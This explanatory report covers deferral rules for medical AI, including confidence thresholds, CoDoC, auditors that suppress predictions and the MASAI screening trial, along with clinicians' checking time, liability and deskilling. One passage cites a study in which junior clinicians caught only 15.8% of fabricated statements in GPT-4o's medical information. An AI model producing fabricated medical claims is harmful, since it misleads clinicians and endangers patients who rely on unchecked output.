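Warnings, sets of diagnoses and practice cases all leave clinicians to decide, for each patient, whether to follow the system. A deferral rule takes over part of that decision by having the system answer only the cases it is likely to get right. Otherwise, the system passes the case to a person or shows nothing. Clinicians then have fewer errors to spot, provided that the rule withholds the system's wrong answers.

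### Answering above a threshold

The simplest rule is to answer whenever the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Kompa and colleagues write this with a selection function g, which gives each patient x a score such as the model's confidence, and a threshold h:

output = f(x) if g(x) ≥ h, and otherwise "I don't know"

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. It misreads 45 of the 100 scans where its confidence is below 0.7, 30 of the 150 between 0.7 and 0.85, 20 of the 250 between 0.85 and 0.95, and 5 of the 500 where its confidence is higher. A clinician reads any scans the model passes on and gets 16% of them wrong.

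| Threshold | Scans the model answers | Model's errors | Model's error rate | Clinician's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 55 | 6.1% | 16 | 71 |
| 0.85 | 750 | 25 | 3.3% | 40 | 65 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 80 | 85 |

The model's error rate falls from 10% when it answers every scan to 1% when it answers half. The rate drops steeply at first and then flattens, because the first scans it passes to the clinician contain the most errors. A developer who looked only at the model's error rate would choose a threshold of 0.95, but patients would then suffer 20 more errors than at 0.85.

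Kompa and colleagues also describe a version that assigns a penalty to abstaining. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and α for "I don't know". The model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than α. If the penalty for abstaining reflects only the clinician's 16% error rate, α is 0.16 and the confidence threshold is 0.84. If it also includes the clinician's time or the patient's wait, α is higher and the model should answer more cases.

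### Learning to defer

A fixed α treats the clinician as equally good at every case. Learning to defer drops that assumption and compares the two for each kind of patient. The model passes on patient x if:

clinician's expected loss for x + cost of the clinician's time < model's expected loss for x

Suppose the model is 75% confident about each of two scans. If clinicians are right on 95% of scans like the first but only 60% of scans like the second, the model should leave the first to the clinician and decide the second itself.

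The losses can also reflect how serious each error is. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 20 and a needless recall has a loss of 1. On one kind of mammogram, the model always outputs "no cancer" and is wrong in 4% of cases, so its expected loss is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. Radiologists miss a cancer in 2% of these cases and recall another 10% of women needlessly, so their expected loss is 0.02 × 20 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.5. If the loss assigned to a radiologist's reading is less than 0.3, the rule should send these mammograms to radiologists, even though they make three times as many errors on them as the model does.

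Setting a plain threshold requires the model's scores and the true diagnoses. Learning to defer also requires records of what a clinician decided about the same patients without seeing the model's answer. Few hospitals have such records, and once the software is in use, it may influence every new decision. Breast screening is an exception, because some programmes record each radiologist's opinion and follow the women for years.

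### CoDoC

Google and DeepMind built their deferral system, CoDoC, partly on such records. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for commercial models that a hospital can't retrain (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, the 2022 preprint of a paper published in 2023). CoDoC takes only the model's confidence score as input. It uses past cases to estimate how the model and the clinicians perform at each score, smooths the estimates, and defers to clinicians in the range of scores where they perform better.

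The smoothing matters because confirmed cancers are rare. One American hospital supplied 7,074 examinations for tuning the rule, but only 26 showed cancer. With so few cancers, many thresholds fit the past cases equally well, and a rule based on just one of them may do badly on new patients.

The researchers tested CoDoC by replaying old decisions. In the test on mammograms from 25,856 British women, the cases it deferred went to the usual two radiologists, with a third to settle disputes. Recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women with the same cancer detection rate. Radiologist readings per mammogram fell from 2.1 to 0.7, so the software decided about two-thirds of cases with no radiologist. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the model raised too many false alarms, although nobody had given it their ages.

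Deferral didn't always help. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced the false alarms of three commercial tuberculosis systems but could not improve on the two best ones. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues gave the rule an unfair advantage by tuning it on the test cases, it gained almost nothing. Those two systems were much better than the radiologists, and their confidence scores did not identify the X-rays where a radiologist would have done better.

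The replay also assumes that radiologists would read a deferred case exactly as they had read it when no software was involved.

### How clinicians respond to silence

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, who had earlier tested clinicians with a biased model, checked this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, to imitate an imperfect rule, and showed "the model defers to you" instead.

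The table covers only the decisions for which the rule would hide the prediction.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but not given it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean that. Or the predictions still on the screen, say for heart failure, may have drawn their attention away from the other causes.

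The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the rise in missed treatments. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. Clinicians gave fewer needless treatments when predictions were hidden, and missed about as many needed ones. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 among those who hadn't, which suggests that people may learn what a hidden prediction means. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference statistically.

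A system can also suppress predictions without notifying the clinician. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained second models, called auditors, to identify when the main model was likely to be wrong or uncertain. They used emergency department records from Vanderbilt in Tennessee and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The main model either predicted at triage whether a patient would enter intensive care or die, or predicted whether a patient would return to the department within 30 days of discharge.

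The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, but a program simulated their response to the AI. It accepted a warning for every patient who was elderly, had a severe complaint, took many drugs, or had many chronic conditions, and for 20% of the others. It never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than the clinician thought. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of three suppression rules in the last column.

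| Task | Clinicians | Model | All predictions shown | Some suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Suppression prevented most of the damage when the model was worse than the clinicians, but lost some of the benefit when the model was better. An auditor can also be far too strict. In one test, the researchers replaced the main model with an artificial one that was right 95% of the time. Showing all of its predictions at triage in Vanderbilt gave an AUROC of 0.941, but with one of the auditors the AUROC was 0.772, the same as for clinicians alone.

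Brown and colleagues also worried that suppression might deprive some groups of patients of useful predictions. None of the rules screened for unfair predictions, but the researchers compared error rates by race, age and sex afterwards. With the realistic model, suppression was often fairer than showing every prediction. Where clinicians were more accurate than the model, their own decisions were at least as fair as those made with suppression.

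Real clinicians, unlike the simulated ones, might wonder why an alert is missing. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 40 of 135 sepsis alerts were right and 10 ill patients had no alert. If an auditor hides 30 doubtful alerts, 6 of them right, the share of correct alerts rises from 30% to 32%. But a nurse can no longer tell those 30 patients, 20% of whom are ill, from the 865 who never triggered an alert, about 1% of whom are ill. Showing "no answer" for the 30 would at least separate the two groups. Clinicians who learn that the software hides its doubtful predictions may also trust the remaining ones too much, which would be dangerous if the model got worse and nobody updated the auditor.

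### The MASAI trial

Some of the best evidence for a rule of this kind comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial in which a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10.

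*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to only one reader each. That averages 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the 44.2% reduction that the trial measured. The detection rates in the table come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other figures are the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

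| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in cancers found at screening is well established (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), but the fall in interval cancers is not. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it did.

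The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

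MASAI tested the scores and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A radiologist who reads a mammogram alone can infer that the software didn't give it the top score, and may look less carefully. The interval cancer rate suggests that any such lapses did little harm overall.

### What it costs to pass a case on

In the MASAI trial, a second radiologist could read a difficult mammogram without the woman noticing. In many places, abstaining burdens the patient much more. Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy was used in Thai clinics where nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they could not darken. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that the software had rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. The strict standard was meant to prevent wrong answers, but patients with a rejected image had to see a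 specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong in the photograph. In the terms used above, α was high, which is a reason to accept more images or pay for better lighting.

A rule also passes on only the cases in which the model has low confidence, so it misses confident errors, like most of those the brain-scan network made, and often misses unfamiliar patients. Auditors have a similar weakness, because Brown and colleagues trained theirs on the main model's answers about its own training data, which provide little information about patients unlike the ones in that data. Local data can help. Dvijotham and colleagues' mammography model became less accurate when they moved it to a new American population, but after they retuned CoDoC on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer, it still outperformed both the model and the radiologists. A hospital without such records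 would have to use a rule tuned on patients from elsewhere.

The rule leaves the clinician with the hardest cases. In the example of 1,000 scans, a threshold of 0.85 sends 250 to the clinician. The model would have got 30% of these wrong, compared with 10% of all scans. A blurred image or an atypical tumour can confuse a person too. If clinicians were also wrong on 30% of the 250 scans, they would make 75 errors instead of 40, and the total would be 100, the same as if the model had judged every scan. A hospital that had measured its clinicians' accuracy only on ordinary scans would have expected a total of 65 errors.

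## How workload, liability and loss of skill affect checking

A deferral rule passes the hardest cases to clinicians, who need time to judge them and enough practice to do so without help. They also need to feel free to disagree with the software. Where working conditions prevent this, clinicians may accept errors they could have detected.

### Minutes saved and minutes spent checking

Let s be the minutes a tool saves on each case before anyone checks its output, c the minutes a full check takes, and k the share of cases the clinician checks:

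net minutes saved per case = s − k × c

Suppose a doctor needs 10 minutes to write an assessment, and software produces a draft that takes 2 minutes to read, saving 8 minutes if the doctor doesn't check it. If a full check against the sources and the patient's record takes 12 minutes, a doctor who checks every draft spends 4 minutes more per case than without the software. Checking two drafts in three breaks even, and checking one in four saves an average of 5 minutes per case. A hospital that books extra patients on the assumption that doctors will save 5 minutes per case is in effect planning for them to leave three-quarters of the drafts unchecked.

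In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the emergency physician Sam Ashoo (2026) divides a full check into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain the claims, judging whether the model interpreted them correctly, and deciding whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step is quick, but the last can mean redoing the original work.

He also cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the fabricated statements in medical information from GPT-4o. Detection didn't improve when more was at stake. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might do better. But if clinicians don't check dangerous cases more carefully, a hospital can't count on them to save their limited checking time for those cases.

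Some checks take much less time. In colonoscopy, software can draw a box around a possible polyp on the doctor's screen. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that this adds an average of 0.15 to 0.57 minutes to the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel. The software also leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps, which makes work for other people. Only the marked spots are quick to check, because the doctor still has to inspect the whole bowel to find any polyp the software missed.

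### Busy days and rare errors

Time pressure gave the AI's estimates more influence over pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. A long working day may have a different effect. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's schedule. The table shows the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancer).

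| | First to third of the day | Fourth to seventh |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |

The AI's benefit disappeared later in the day. Ordinary tiredness should also have lowered detection without AI, so the doctors may have stopped paying attention to the alerts. But the patients with later appointments may have differed from the earlier ones.

Checking is hardest to keep up when errors are rare. Suppose a two-minute check catches 80% of a tool's errors. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a doctor who makes 100 checks spends 200 minutes and catches four errors, or one every 50 minutes. At an error rate of 1%, the doctor catches one every 250 minutes.

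People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A doctor checking an accurate system for its occasional mistakes has a similar task, though the volunteers weren't clinicians.

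### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Doctors who find time to check may still hesitate to overrule the software. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that mock jurors are harder on radiologists who miss something the AI had flagged. The study, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality, and the researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

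| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, which Bettelheim describes as a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when the AI had flagged it. Fewer did so when they knew the AI's error rate.

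An AI's error rate matters in court because the jury sees an unrepresentative case. If a radiologist dismisses 20 of the AI's flags and is right about 19 of them, only the patient whose flag was wrongly dismissed has a reason to sue. Jurors who aren't told the error rate know only that the AI was right in this case and the radiologist was wrong.

A radiologist who thinks a flagged scan is normal is legally safest ordering another test. If the flag is false, the patient has a needless test, which rarely leads to a lawsuit. Bernstein worries that this will encourage "defensive medicine", with higher costs and more anxious patients. The incentive is equally strong whether the flag is right or wrong, so it should make doctors accept more correct flags and more false ones. That could help where a model is usually right when it disagrees with the doctor. With software like the sepsis models, whose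 alerts are mostly false, it would mainly produce unnecessary tests and treatment.

An AI that also missed the bleed gives weaker protection against liability. Participants sided with the patient six points less often in that case than when there was no AI, but each group had about 260 people or fewer, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Reading the scan twice

In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same researchers then tested whether a radiologist's working method affects blame. According to Penn State, the 282 participants considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If the two groups were about the same size, the 22-point gap has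 a margin of error of about 11 points.

The radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions, so the participants were judging how much care the radiologist had taken. As AJMC (2026) notes, the study can't predict the results of real trials, and it doesn't show whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

This kind of legal protection also takes time. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues expect two readings to take longer than one, though they think accuracy may improve. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, AI reduced the number of readings per mammogram from 2 to about 1.1. If radiologists had done each of those readings twice, once before and once after seeing the AI's result, there would have been about 2.2 readings per mammogram. AI would then have saved no reading time,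 assuming both readings took equally long.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, says clinicians could face a negligence claim if they reject a correct AI output and become a "liability sink" if they follow a wrong one. Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that product liability law in England and Wales generally doesn't cover stand-alone software, so an injured patient may have little choice but to allege negligence. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports a more reassuring result for doctors from an earlier jury experiment by Tobia and colleagues, in which potential jurors viewed the use of AI in choosing treatment surprisingly favourably.

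Developers have sometimes avoided liability through their contracts. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its licence left the final medical decision to doctors.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws that would make vendors liable when a defective product harms a patient. Hospitals and insurers would be responsible for harm from products they require doctors to use. The AMA also wants protection for doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

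Protecting doctors who reject the software's advice would reduce the pressure to agree with a flag they doubt. Moving liability for faulty advice to vendors would be fairer to doctors who can't inspect the software, but it would also give them less reason to check its advice.

### Colonoscopy without AI

A doctor who has the time and legal freedom to disagree still needs the skill to notice an error. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that over-reliance on AI would make them lose their skills. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, doctors performed some colonoscopies with the software and some without. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the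 three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes the results for the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this drop was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

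The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were selected at random. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, but this can't explain the drop, because men are more likely to have adenomas and detection should have risen slightly.

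Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

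van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the task, which is harmful only if hospitals let the original skill lapse. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the software switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

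A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

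| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Three of the six experienced Norwegian doctors improved and three got worse. As a group, their odds of finding such a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times the original.

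The trial didn't exactly replicate the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did colonoscopies without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors no longer use the software. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it. Some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

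A real loss of skill could be hard to notice while the software is working. Suppose the software marks 85 of 100 adenomas, and the doctor confirms them all and finds 9 of the 15 it missed, for a total of 94. If the doctor's own detection falls by a fifth, roughly the relative drop in Poland, the doctor finds about 7 of the 15 and the total falls only to 92. A hospital that monitored only the total would probably miss the change, even though the doctor now finds fewer than half of the adenomas the software misses.

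### What the rules expect of clinicians

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article mentions by name), interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need outside certification, including many medical devices.

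Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but checking takes more than awareness. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when given flawed advice. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a check, so a doctor could have every means of overriding a system but only 15 seconds to read each output.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar assumption when it decides which software to regulate. Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them, and if it meets other conditions. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption. The FDA explains the conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. In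 the 2022 version, the FDA acknowledged that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information.

Physicians may be able to review the basis for a recommendation but not have time to do so. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may have no way to verify those inputs. The FDA is considering a new framework for medical devices that use AI, but much of the AI in health care falls outside its authority. Device makers want the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid adding monitoring requirements that are not based on a product's risk.

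Ashoo quotes the April 2024 policy of the federation of American medical boards, which license doctors. Under the policy, physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. The federation accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects the physician to interpret the output and justify the decision. This is reasonable when doctors choose a tool and decide how carefully to check it, but harder to defend when a hospital requires the tool and books too many patients for doctors to check its output.

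A February 2026 resolution from Brazil's medical council addresses some of these pressures. According to GZH's *A mão que sabia ver e desaprendeu* (2026), it leaves the final decision to the doctor, forbids punishing doctors who reject an algorithm's advice, and bars institutions from setting targets that override clinical judgement. But as the column points out, the rule can't train doctors, so a doctor may be free to reject a recommendation and still lack the skill to see that it is wrong.
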